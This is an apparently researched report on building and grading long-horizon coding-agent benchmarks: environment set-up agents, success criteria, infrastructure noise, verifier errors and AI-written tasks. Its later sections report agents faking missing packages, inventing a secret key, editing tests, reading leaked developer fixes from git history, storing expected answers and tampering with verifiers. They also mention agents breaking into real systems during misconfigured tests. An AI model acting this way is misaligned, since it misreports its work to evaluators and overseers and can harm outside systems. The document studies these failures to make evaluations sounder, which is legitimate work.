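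A fixed pipeline, in which a model read selected files, wrote the commands and revised them from the error logs, succeeded 12.1% of the time. The same model working as an agent in an interactive loop succeeded 27.1% of the time. With ten attempts per repository, the pipeline succeeded at least once on 15.7% of repositories and the agent on 62.7%. Retrying helps an agent much more, presumably because each attempt can take a different path.

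Repo2Run, from 2025, was one of the first of these agents. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) explains how it works. Repo2Run saves a snapshot of the container before any command that might change it, and restores the snapshot if the command fails. When the tests are ready to run, Repo2Run converts the commands it kept into a Dockerfile and rebuilds the environment from it.

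This would not help with DataHub, where the harmful command succeeded. HerAgent instead groups commands into blocks, such as system packages, language versions, project libraries and test tools. Each block ends with a check and a saved checkpoint. If a block fails and repairs within it don't help, the model proposes an earlier block as the cause, and HerAgent restores the checkpoint from before that block. For DataHub, this means keeping the system packages and redoing everything from the choice of Node onward.

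HerAgent also writes each successful repair back into the recipe and replays the recipe in a clean container. Without this write-back, final success on 54 repositories fell from 90.7% to 25.9%. The agent had repaired the live containers, but the recipes couldn't recreate them.

RepoLaunch avoids part of this problem by freezing the live container. It works on Linux and Windows, in languages from Python to Rust, and divides the work among several agents. One agent picks a starting image, another installs and compiles, searching the web when it gets stuck, and a third checks the result. The last agent reduces the command history to the few commands that rebuild the project and run its tests, and writes a small program that turns the test output into a list of passes and failures. That program was the most common point of failure in the final stage for every language.

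### What the success rates mean

Published success rates run from under 20% to over 90%, and much of the spread comes from how each group defines success. Repo2Run set up 86% of 420 Python repositories, but by a lenient criterion. It runs pytest in a mode that finds the tests without executing them, so a repository can pass even if all its tests would fail.

Li and colleagues compared Repo2Run with RepoLaunch, counting a task as a success if more than half of its tests passed. Repo2Run succeeded on 25 of 42 Python tasks (60%). *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applied stricter criteria in an audit of 100 Python repositories, and Repo2Run passed on no more than 45. The two studies also used different repositories and models, so the stricter criteria may not explain the whole decline.

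The SetupX audit uses two agents. A "prosecutor" looks for faults by importing libraries, trying the commands in the documentation and running the tests, and a "judge" checks each accusation by running its own commands. For three specialised set-up tools, the tools' own checks gave success rates 23 to 52 percentage points higher than the audit did. The largest gap was for a check that looks for missing imports without running anything. It passed 90% of repositories, but only 38% passed once the prosecutor imported the libraries. SetupX's own set-up agent passed the audit on 92% of repositories, compared with 73% for Anthropic's Claude Code. That comparison comes from the people who designed the audit, and the same model did the set-up and the judging.

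| System | What counts as success | Success rate | Model cost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repo2Run | pytest can find the tests | 86% of 420 Python repositories | $3.56 per repository | Environments only |
| RepoLaunch | Most tests pass, including those of core functions | About 78% of builds | About $1.70 per launch | 1,077 tasks in six language groups, plus 65 for Windows |
| SWE-rebench V2 | The test suite runs without set-up errors | About 20% of repositories, one attempt each | About $0.09 per attempt | 32,079 tasks in 20 languages |
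| HerAgent | The recipe replays cleanly and passes the benchmark's own check | 90.7% of 54 repositories, best of three attempts | About $0.30 per repository | Environments only |

HerAgent's success rate was lower for a single attempt, ranging from 69% to 76% of the same repositories across the three rounds.

Badertdinov and colleagues could accept a 20% success rate because they had plenty of repositories to choose from. They tried each of 21,692 repositories once, spent about $1,900 on model calls for set-up, and kept tasks from the 3,617 that passed every later check. Computing was the larger burden, since building 583,809 images took about 26,400 machine-hours, or nearly 50 minutes for each task they kept. This approach suits producing training data in bulk, but an evaluator who wants a long task in one particular codebase can't switch to another repository when set-up fails.

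*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is at the expensive end, with $891,000 spent on 45,320 Python environments, or about $20 each. The team's agents revised the Dockerfile and the test script until the tests failed without the fix and passed with it. Another agent then read the logs for shortcuts, such as a script that always reports success. Many environments still held tasks that were trivial or impossible. The team spent another $576,000 on trial runs and selection, which left about 9,000 environments that they considered good enough for training.

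A task needs more than a working environment. RepoLaunch attempted 3,320 environments for its six language groups on Linux and ended with 1,077 tasks, at a cost of roughly $5 in model calls per finished task. Many of the rejected candidates had built correctly, but their pull requests contained no test that changed from fail to pass.

Stronger models have raised the success rates. The original *SWE-rebench* (2025) found a working setup recipe for 31% of its repositories, and models in *Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025) configured between 17% and 38%. On 152 tasks from existing benchmarks, RepoLaunch built working environments for 78.9% with GPT-5 and 90.8% with Claude Sonnet 5. *EnvAgent* (2026) reports working environments for 67% to 91% of scientific code repositories, depending on the model. For an ordinary project that fits in one container, an agent can now usually build the environment for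 a few dollars or less.

### When no correct environment exists

Some repositories need a package that an outsider cannot get. Matter built four small repositories of this kind to see what agents would do. In one, the required package was on a private server and the agent had no password, so the only honest response was to report that set-up was impossible.

Agents in both Repo2Run and SetupX usually wrote a fake package with the right name, which let the tests pass. SetupX's agent did this in all 16 runs without a rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs with an explicit rule in the prompt. In a modified real project, SetupX's agent invented a missing secret key and edited a test to match. Both systems marked most of the faked environments as successful, despite SetupX's more demanding checks.

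Matter got better results from a small purpose-built agent that had both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. Matter tried two models, and neither cheated in any of 16 runs. Adding the same rule and way to stop to Repo2Run worked only after Matter also replaced its prompt with one that put less weight on passing tests.

These are small experiments on repositories designed to be impossible. But the fault they expose would be serious in a benchmark, because a task built on a fake library could measure work on a program that doesn't exist. Comparing test results before and after the fix might not reveal the fake library, since the bug and its fix may be in code that never uses it. A builder who relies on agents should at least have them list every file they created and confirm that each package came from a real source.

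### What long tasks add

Nearly all the figures so far are for projects that fit in one container. A chat service or an online shop may also need a database, a message queue and several programs that communicate with each other. Badertdinov and colleagues exclude such systems and list this as one of their main limitations. In Li and colleagues' analysis of failed RepoLaunch builds, a missing database or Docker server caused up to a tenth of the failures, depending on the language. They call this the most difficult case for a single container.

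Zhou and colleagues tested the harder case of connected repositories, such as a client and its server, using 22 groups. People reviewed the results and found that SetupX fully set up 6 groups and Qwen Code, a general coding agent, fully set up one. Each completed most or all of the setup for 17 groups. In the mostly complete setups, the services typically started, but some repositories lacked a test tool or had libraries that did not match their stated requirements. An agent can save an engineer much of the work on a multi-service environment, but someone still has to finish and check it.

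Project size also causes build failures. 61% of RepoLaunch's failed C and C++ builds ran out of time or memory, with each command limited to 30 minutes. Li and colleagues expect that higher limits would fix most of these.

Tasks that need a graphics chip are harder to package, because a container can hold the CUDA libraries a program uses but not the chip or its driver. The evaluator has to supply a suitable machine for every run. The chip model also affects the result. In a task like cuda_backtesting, the same solution might reach the thirtyfold speedup on one chip but not on another.

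A run that lasts for days needs a way to recover from a crash. The snapshots in HerAgent and SetupX use Docker's "commit" command, which saves the container's files but not its running programs or memory. After a crash, an evaluator would have to restart the database and reload the agent's record of its work. Data that Docker keeps outside the container, often including database files, needs a separate backup.

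Long projects also depend on more packages, and any of them can disappear. Fu and colleagues protect the construction stage with package mirrors (local or alternative copies of the public download sites) and their own copies of the repositories. Badertdinov and colleagues install everything before freezing the image, so the tests need no downloads. Their 32,079 images take up 26 tebibytes. Even then, a task can break if the solution needs a new package or the program contacts an outside website.

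These offline copies also make it possible to cut off the network. Internet access helps agents build environments. Without web search, RepoLaunch's success rate fell from 78.9% to 71.7%. An agent solving the finished task usually shouldn't have internet access, since the answer may be online. A builder can leave the network open during construction and close it before the test begins, allowing only the services the task requires. Blocking the network also protects outside systems. In several incidents in 2026, agents broke into real systems during misconfigured tests that were connected to the internet. An evaluator should test the block from inside the container before the agent starts.

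### Task formats and runners

A finished environment still has to be shared in a form that other evaluators can run. A common format comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Epoch AI describes a Terminal-Bench task as a folder with an instruction, a Docker environment and a test script. Harbor, the framework that now runs these tasks, adds a configuration file for settings such as time and memory limits.

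Harbor starts the container, runs the agent and then runs the verifier. Because every task has the same layout, an evaluator can swap in another model or scaffold without changing the task, and another group can write new tasks for the same runner. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the format for its 46 tasks, in fields from robotics to climate science. Its grader runs inside the container at the end, so it can read the files and also check whether a service responds.

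Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, is more general and can run both question-and-answer tests and agents in containers. An Inspect task is Python code that combines a set of problems, a solver (the scaffold) and a scorer (the verifier). METR moved to Inspect from Vivaria, a platform it had developed in 2023.

The move let METR check how much a runner affects the result. It ran five models on its original tasks under both platforms and estimated these time horizons:

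| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The differences went in both directions, but they were significant for only two models, GPT-4o and o3, and for only three individual tasks. METR closely examined the outliers and found no common cause.

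The platforms agreed even more closely on the enlarged set of 228 tasks, where o3's estimate was 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect. Changing the tasks had a larger effect. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR adopted the new tasks and Inspect together, and METR attributes such shifts mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. Evaluators can evidently switch platforms and keep their results comparable, but they have to rerun some models to show this.

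### How the environment changes the score

Two evaluators can use the same runner and image and still get different scores, because one may give the container more memory than the other. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

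The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced memory limits. Container software has one setting for how much memory to reserve for a container and another for how much the container can use before it is killed. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure, so even a brief spike above it killed the container. The official leaderboard ran on a more lenient system.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with six levels of resources, from the strict limit to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% without a limit. The success rate barely changed up to three times the recommended resources, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. It rose by almost four percentage points between that level and no limit, for a total gain of six points over the strict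 limit.

The later gain comes instead from methods that an agent can use only with ample memory. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data-science libraries. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed under either limit. The memory limit therefore helps determine which approaches score well on the benchmark.

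Anthropic recommends setting the two figures separately, with enough room between them to absorb spikes but not enough to raise scores. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. The right multiple will differ for other benchmarks. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

Time limits have a similar effect, especially on long tasks. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench stops each run at 90 minutes. Runs by MiniMax M3 averaged 90.0 minutes, so nearly all of them hit the limit, while runs by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 71. Some of the difference between their scores may therefore come from speed. Terminal-Bench's maintainers recalibrated version 4.0 with Anthropic's method and gave every task the same eight-hour limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

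They also adopted a numbering rule so that evaluators know what to do after a change. A new first number means the environment or the tasks have changed and everyone must rerun their agents. A new second number means only the verifier has changed, so evaluators can regrade the old submissions. A new third number means existing scores are still valid.

Some tests, called flaky tests, pass or fail at random, perhaps because they depend on timing or test order. A flaky test can reject a correct solution. Badertdinov and colleagues ran each candidate task three times and dropped any whose results changed, which removed 970 of 33,049. Three runs will miss many tests that rarely fail. A test that fails one time in 50 has a 94% chance of passing all three (0.98³).

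Scores also vary because agents behave differently from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) analysed 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run was picked. Repeated runs average out this variation, but not the effect of a memory limit that is the same every time. Anthropic suggests treating leaderboard gaps of less than three points with scepticism unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

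## How can hours of work be graded reliably?

Even in a stable environment, a verifier can give the wrong verdict. It can accept a solution that doesn't do what the instructions ask (a *false positive*) or reject one that does (a *false negative*, as in the pyreverse task). Both errors are more likely on long tasks, because a verifier for a week of work has to cover far more behaviour than one for a small bug fix.

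### What each kind of verifier gets wrong

Most benchmarks use hidden unit tests, which call parts of the submitted code and compare the results with expected values. These tests take little compute to run, but they catch only the faults their author thought of. They also reject correct code when they depend on one developer's internal design. Datacurve tried to avoid this in DeepSWE with hand-written verifiers that, according to Epoch AI, check observable behaviour rather than a specific implementation.

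Some verifiers compare output exactly, as MirrorCode's do. In one SWE-Marathon task, the agent rewrites BioFabric, a Java tool for drawing networks, in Rust, and about 560 tests check that the output matches the original's byte for byte. Exact comparison also rejects output with harmless differences, such as a new timestamp or a rounding difference in the last digit. Desai and colleagues therefore relax the comparison in some tasks. When an agent ports a blog from Ruby to Rust, the verifier compares the structure of the pages and ignores fields that change with every request. Each relaxation makes it easier for a real error to pass.

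Performance thresholds make the verdict depend on timing, which varies from run to run. In another SWE-Marathon task, the agent writes a GPU program for one operation in AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures. The verifier checks correctness on 20 cases, then times the program on ten input sizes. The median time for each size must be at most 10.4 milliseconds. Using the median prevents one slow run from deciding the result, but a program close to the limit could still pass one day and fail another.

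SWE-Marathon's browser agents try common user tasks, such as signing up or finding a channel, and a separate model scores the recorded evidence against a *rubric*, or list of criteria. One submitted chat service passed all its backend tests, but the browser agent found that new users could not get past the registration window. However, a browser agent can misread a screen or overlook a button. Desai and colleagues use it only for layout and usability, and use conventional tests for security and data integrity.

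Model judges can also apply a rubric to code. Senior SWE-Bench uses a taste judge to catch work that passes its tests but that a maintainer would reject. But judges make mistakes too. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 517 transcripts covering 54 kinds of reward hacking, in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the cases. It also cites an experiment in which model judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did. Judges are therefore useful alongside tests, but it is risky to rely on them alone.

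### Credit for part of the work

Most of these verifiers give a single pass or fail. In one SWE-Marathon attempt at the C compiler task, Claude Opus 4.7 saw that it had passed 778 of the 780 visible tests, submitted its work and scored zero.

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench instead divides each task into subtasks and gives each one a score between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues combine them in a weighted average:

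$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here r_k is the score for subtask k and w_k is its weight. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that finds extreme weather in climate data. The program now runs (1), finds half of the hidden events (0.5) and doesn't produce a correct final report (0). If the report has twice the weight of each of the other two subtasks, R is 1.5 divided by 4, or 0.375.

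Some checks are pass-or-fail, while others measure how close a result is to its target or average scores over many episodes of a game. The grader looks only at the final state of the container, so an agent can take any route to the goal. Simple public checks count for little, and most of the score comes from hidden cases with harder inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values or rotated images.

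Li and colleagues made 782 runs with 17 models. Only 6.4% scored at least 0.95, their usual threshold for solving a task, and 30.8% scored below 0.05. The other 62.8% made some progress that pass-or-fail grading would have recorded as failure. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, for instance, solved no tasks but averaged 0.25 and 0.10. Partial scores can also keep a benchmark informative for longer as models improve.

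Partial scores need careful interpretation because rankings based on them depend on weights the builders chose, and a half-finished payment system may be worth nothing to its owner. Partial credit can also reward cheating. Desai and colleagues warn that a submission caught by their anti-cheating checks gets a final score of zero but can still earn a high partial score on the other tests. They use partial scores only to diagnose failures.

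### How wrong verdicts change a score

Let p be the share of an agent's solutions that are actually correct. FN is the share of correct solutions that the verifier rejects, and FP is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The reported score is then

$$\text{observed score} = p(1 - FN) + (1 - p)FP$$

Suppose that p is 0.60, FP is 0.08 and FN is 0.25. The verifier accepts 75% of the correct solutions, which adds 45 points to the score, and 8% of the wrong ones, which adds 3.2. The reported score is about 48%, well below the true 60%. The same error rates have a different effect on weaker and stronger agents:

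| Solutions that are correct | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 24% | 24% |
| 60% | 48% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 100% | 75% |

When an agent's true success rate is below about 24%, false positives outnumber false negatives and the benchmark overstates that rate. Above that point, the benchmark understates it, and even a perfect agent scores only 75%. Differences between agents also shrink, because each additional percentage point of true success adds only 0.67 points to the score. Running the agent more times does not fix these errors, because an unfair test rejects the same correct solution every time.

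### Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro

The error rates in that example are similar to those Datacurve reported in its audit of SWE-bench Pro, which found 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. Datacurve is a startup with a commercial interest in the result, and it published the audit while introducing DeepSWE, its own competing benchmark. However, it publicly released DeepSWE's tasks and the agents' transcripts, so others can check them.

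According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A model judge then decided whether each solution worked, and Datacurve compared the judge's decisions with the verifier's.

The error rates VentureBeat gives, 8.5% and 24%, must be shares of all the attempts reviewed, because they add up to roughly 32%, the share of those attempts on which it reports the verifiers were wrong. Its wording suggests that they are shares of wrong and correct solutions, like FP and FN in the formula, but then the overall error rate would have to fall between 8.5% and 24%.

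If 60% of the solutions were correct, the verifiers would have rejected 40% of the correct solutions (24% of all attempts) and accepted about 21% of the wrong ones (8.5% of all attempts). The observed score would be 44.5%. A perfect model would score only 60% if the verifiers kept rejecting correct work at that 40% rate.

Neither ceiling applies to every model, since Claude Fable 5 has scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Newer models may be better at guessing what the hidden tests expect, or may have seen the original fixes in training. The audit is also small enough that one broken task, with its roughly 30 attempts, could shift the error rate by more than three percentage points. Datacurve would also have counted the judge's mistakes as the verifier's.

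OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also found errors large enough to distort scores. An automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. Agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the total). Experienced engineers reviewed the same flagged tasks and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Many of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict or instructions that left out something the tests required. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, as it had already done with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's percentages count tasks and Datacurve's count attempts, so the similar totals are partly a coincidence.

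### When agents target the verifier

Some false positives come from reward hacking. Datacurve found that SWE-bench Pro's containers included each project's later history, which contained the developer's fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the fix in more than 12% of their reviewed attempts. These attempts made up about 25% and 18% of their passes, respectively. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this. DeepSWE's containers hold only the starting version of the code.

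SWE-Marathon gives agents hours to look for weaknesses in the verifier. Desai and colleagues had a model judge read the transcript and submitted work from all 1,300 attempts and rate how suspicious each one was. The agent took at least one step towards bypassing the verifier in 13.8% of attempts. The submitted work contained a clear bypass in 132 attempts (10.2%), none of which received a passing score.

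GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Typical methods were storing expected answers, interfering with the tests, and passing off an existing program as new work. Cheating used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as an honest attempt at the same task.

The benchmark guards against cheating at several stages. Before release, maintainers check each task for weaknesses and have an agent try to cheat on it. During some runs, network controls keep the agent from finding a solution online. These controls did little against the bypasses that Desai and colleagues observed, which all targeted files and programs inside the container. Scoring therefore includes further checks, which differ by task. The verifier may confirm that the test files and build tools are unchanged, run the program on new inputs, or remove the original program before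 testing the copy.

Finding no successful cheating is a good result, but the judge and the checks can only detect cheating that leaves a trace. If an agent had bypassed the verifier undetected by either, the audit would have counted its work as an honest pass, so Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds.

Zhao and colleagues measure the problem differently with SpecBench, a set of 30 tasks ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run a visible set of tests, each covering one feature. A held-out set tests the same features in combination, without adding requirements. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test would do both in a single query. The gap between the two pass rates shows how far the visible tests overstate the quality of the work.

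The abstract reports that this gap grows by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper gives 27 points and shows that the trend is for the 90th percentile, so it describes the attempts with the largest gaps, not typical ones. On this trend, going from the parser to the kernel would add about 50 points. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), so code size is a poor guide to the gap on any one task.

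The paper calls the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores reward hacking, but deliberate cheating was rare. In the clearest case, an agent built a "compiler" that only looked up stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search program discarded it because its visible score was lower. More often, agents built features that worked on their own but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

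When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but grew by 25 points for the C compiler. A builder who gives agents visible tests should therefore also keep a hidden set that tests features in combination.

### Using AI to find a verifier's mistakes

AI can look for false positives by writing tests for solutions that have already passed. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. An agent breaks the instructions into requirements and notes which the official tests cover. It then reads the submitted code, looks for requirements that the code may violate, and writes a test for each suspected fault. The test counts only if the submission fails it and the reference solution passes. A second agent then checks whether the instructions require the tested behaviour.

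This process refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts across five benchmarks, including these four:

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon (two tasks) | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

The DeepSWE result is hard to reconcile with Datacurve's audit, which found that DeepSWE's verifiers almost never made mistakes. Datacurve found that the verifiers wrongly accepted a solution in 0.3% of attempts. Yao and colleagues refuted 1,240 accepted solutions, which is 20% of the attempts they looked at.

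Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each audit counts as a failure. In the DeepSWE task that adds a step setting to the ABS language, one refuted solution works on ordinary lists but fails when a program assigns a list to itself in reverse order. A judge asked whether the feature works might reasonably say yes, while TestJack needs only one proven fault to count it as a failure. A skilled person's week of work might well contain a few such faults.

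The result also depends on what the instructions clearly require. Yao and colleagues tried reusing tests written for one attempt on all the other attempts at the same task, which takes less work than the full audit. This rejected 64% of DeepSWE's passes, but the full audit confirmed only about half of those rejections, mostly because the instructions were unclear about the tested behaviour. Datacurve's 0.3% looks too low, given that each refutation comes with a test that anyone can rerun. The 43.5% is better read as the share of passes with some demonstrable fault than as the share that failed to do the job. TestJack also examines only passes, so it can lower a score but never raise one.

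Agents can find false negatives by writing alternative solutions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training collection. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol first looked for tests that require something the task description doesn't. For each suspicious test, they wrote a fix that follows the description but differs from the developer's fix on that point. If the official tests reject an otherwise valid fix, the error is real. The audit found such errors in 1,091 tasks, and both models confirmed 963 of them. The models also tried to repair tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description without giving away the answer, but only 184 of 588 attempts passed a new audit.

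These methods still rely on a model's reading of the instructions. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, tried to reduce that reliance by studying competitive programming, where each problem has many accepted solutions. They gave an agent a problem from the Japanese contest site AtCoder and one accepted solution, and asked it to write inputs that might expose bugs. The agent saw neither the official tests nor the submissions being audited. The researchers then ran its inputs on 20,375 submissions that AtCoder had accepted for 106 problems.

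When a submission failed, several checks tested whether the failure was real. Eight accepted solutions supplied the expected answer, and slow but simple programs settled disputes. A separate program, written from the problem statement alone, rejected any input that broke the problem's rules. OpenAI's Codex alone found 589 faulty submissions, and five agents together found 906, or 4.4% of the sample. People reviewed 203 of these findings and overturned none.

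Without checks on the failed tests, the audit would have marked many correct programs as wrong. Codex's tests had produced 729 repeatable failures, and Xie and colleagues withdrew 140 of them because the expected answer was wrong or the difference was only a rounding error. Across all five agents, they also dropped 1,094 submissions that had failed only on inputs the problem didn't allow.

AtCoder's own tests still caught slightly more of the known bugs, at 93.6% compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' tests, so agent-written tests work best as a supplement. Being able to run code also helped. On newer problems from another contest site, an agent's tests caught 90% of the faulty solutions, while tests that the same model wrote in a single response caught 67%. However, a long task usually has only one reference solution, so a builder can't compare eight answers to settle what is correct.

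AI can also search for shortcuts before a benchmark is released. SWE-Marathon's maintainers found and fixed 12 exploits this way. Once a benchmark is in use, models can review transcripts for behavior that the score doesn't show, such as an attempt to cheat that the agent abandoned before failing honestly.

### Why people still review the results

People still find faults that agents miss. In OpenAI's audit, each flagged task went to five engineers, who formed their own view before reading the automated analysis. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. The engineers were also more likely than the agents to find several faults in one task.

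Some disputes, such as the one over the ABS solution, are about what the instructions fairly require, and running more code can't settle them. In the SWE-Gym audit, the two models debated each other's findings on 374 tasks, usually because they had disagreed or were unsure. Even so, 128 of the final false-negative verdicts still had only one model's support. Two models can also agree and both be wrong. Someone has to decide what counts as success and record the decision, so that every agent is graded by the same standard.

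METR uses automation to decide which runs people should read. A full evaluation produces about 1,000 runs, too many for people to read every transcript carefully. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag possible reward hacking, and several people then examine those runs and agree on any score changes. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish, since a run that was cut short may be poor evidence of the model's ability. The evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs could in theory finish in about a day.

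## How much of a task can AI design and write?

AI can draft almost every part of a software task once someone has decided what the task should be. AI is weaker at making that decision and at judging whether the finished task is good.

### Finding the idea

A good idea for a long task should describe work that matters to someone, is hard for current agents, and has an outcome that a verifier can check. In its capability update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tested whether models can come up with such ideas. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs.

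Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

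The two statements are compatible if the bar marks a design worth discussing and "useful" means one that METR would adopt, but Newsroom America does not define either term. In any case, models improved a good deal in a year and still did not produce designs that METR clearly wanted. Newsroom America gives no scores for designs by people, which makes the failure harder to interpret, since most first ideas from human researchers probably fail too. The scores also reflect what one organisation's staff needed at the time, and the staff might reject a sound proposal because it resembled something they already had.

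In an earlier test, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before its release and found that, on an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Such choices are a large part of evaluation design. Someone who sets a C compiler task, for instance, has to decide whether the speed of the compiled programs counts, and how much.

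Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, has a similar impression from *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved research problems in mathematics. Each problem has to be unsolved and reasonably interesting, and a program has to be able to check its solution. Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that the bottleneck is coming up with problems, and that AI systems are not very good at finding ones that fit. This is one builder's view, and the constraints are unusual, since a software task doesn't have to be something nobody has done before.

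Builders can cope with the shortage of ideas by finding a single idea that produces many tasks. Tom Adamczewski, the research engineer behind MirrorCode, wanted a type of task whose difficulty could rise by several orders of magnitude without changing the set-up. Rebuilding a command-line program fits, because the program can be a tiny utility that lists files or, in principle, software with tens of millions of lines of code. Each new task then needs only a suitable program, and AI can help find and prepare those programs even if it would never have thought of the benchmark.

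### Writing the specification

A model that can see the solution and the tests can write fluent instructions in seconds, but it is harder to mention everything the tests require without giving away how to do it. In the SWE-Gym audit, even with the missing requirement identified, models successfully repaired the task description in less than a third of attempts. Some of those tasks may have had other faults that rewording couldn't fix, but repairing a description is a much narrower job than writing a specification for weeks of work.

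Models also misread specifications. METR saw Claude Mythos 5 occasionally misinterpret nuanced instructions in difficult software tasks. If a builder asks a model whether the instructions it wrote are clear, the model may therefore wrongly say yes. The builder learns more by giving the instructions to an agent that has not seen the solution and reading what it builds. If two competent agents build different things and the tests accept only one, the instructions are ambiguous.

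More detailed instructions make a task fairer, but they can also make it easier. Adamczewski noted that MirrorCode gives the agent the exact output the program must print for any input, so the agent can measure its own progress. Agents worked productively through many times the length of their *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once, by summarising earlier work as they went. An AI author that fills every gap in the instructions may remove the need for the planning and judgement that the builder wanted to test.

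### How can AI write a solution to a task that AI can't do?

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June found that agents complete projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify. Such agents can write reference solutions for many long tasks. But a benchmark is most informative when it includes tasks that the best agents fail, and an agent that fails a task cannot write a reference solution for it under the same conditions.

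The AI author therefore needs an advantage over the solver, such as more time, more attempts or a detailed plan. Agents completed nearly all the guided versions of Snorkel AI's unsolved tasks, which shows how much a plan can help. A solution from a guided run can serve as the reference for the unguided task if someone checks it.

The largest advantage comes from starting with the answer and hiding it. For example, ProgramBench removes a program's source code and uses the original working program as the reference.

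SWE-smith, which Yang, Lieret and other members of the SWE-bench group released in 2025, applied the same principle to bugs. SWE-bench's builders had to find a fix and then reconstruct the environment around it. SWE-smith begins with a project that already works and breaks it:

1. An agent installs the project and gets its tests running, with some human checking. All the tasks from that project share this environment.
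2. The pipeline creates candidate bugs. A model may insert a subtle error into a function, or rewrite the function from its description and get it wrong. An ordinary program can also make mechanical changes, such as reversing a condition. Other candidates undo an old pull request or combine several bugs.
3. The pipeline runs the tests and keeps a candidate only if at least one test that used to pass now fails.
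4. A model reads the change and the failing test, then writes a bug report in the style of a GitHub issue.

The original code is the reference solution and the project's existing tests are the verifier. When a model inserted errors deliberately, 56% of candidates broke a test, compared with 35% when it rewrote whole functions. The pipeline produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories for about $1,360, or less than three cents each. That total included written bug reports for only about 10,000 of the tasks.

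These tasks are short, with a median change of five lines. Combining unrelated bugs adds work but little dependency between the steps. To produce a long task, a pipeline of this kind would need to remove something that many parts of a program rely on, so that the agent has to redesign those parts together.

### Writing the tests

Agents can write more tests than most people would attempt, as one did for ProgramBench. But an agent that has read the source code can easily write tests that rely on information the solver doesn't have, as the dispute over seqtk's undocumented commands shows.

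Being able to run programs helps an AI author a lot, because it can discard any test that a known correct reference solution fails. This catches simple mistakes in the expected output, but not tests that require the reference solution's particular design, since the reference solution will always pass those. A second, independently written solution is a better check, and AI can often write one for less than a person would charge.

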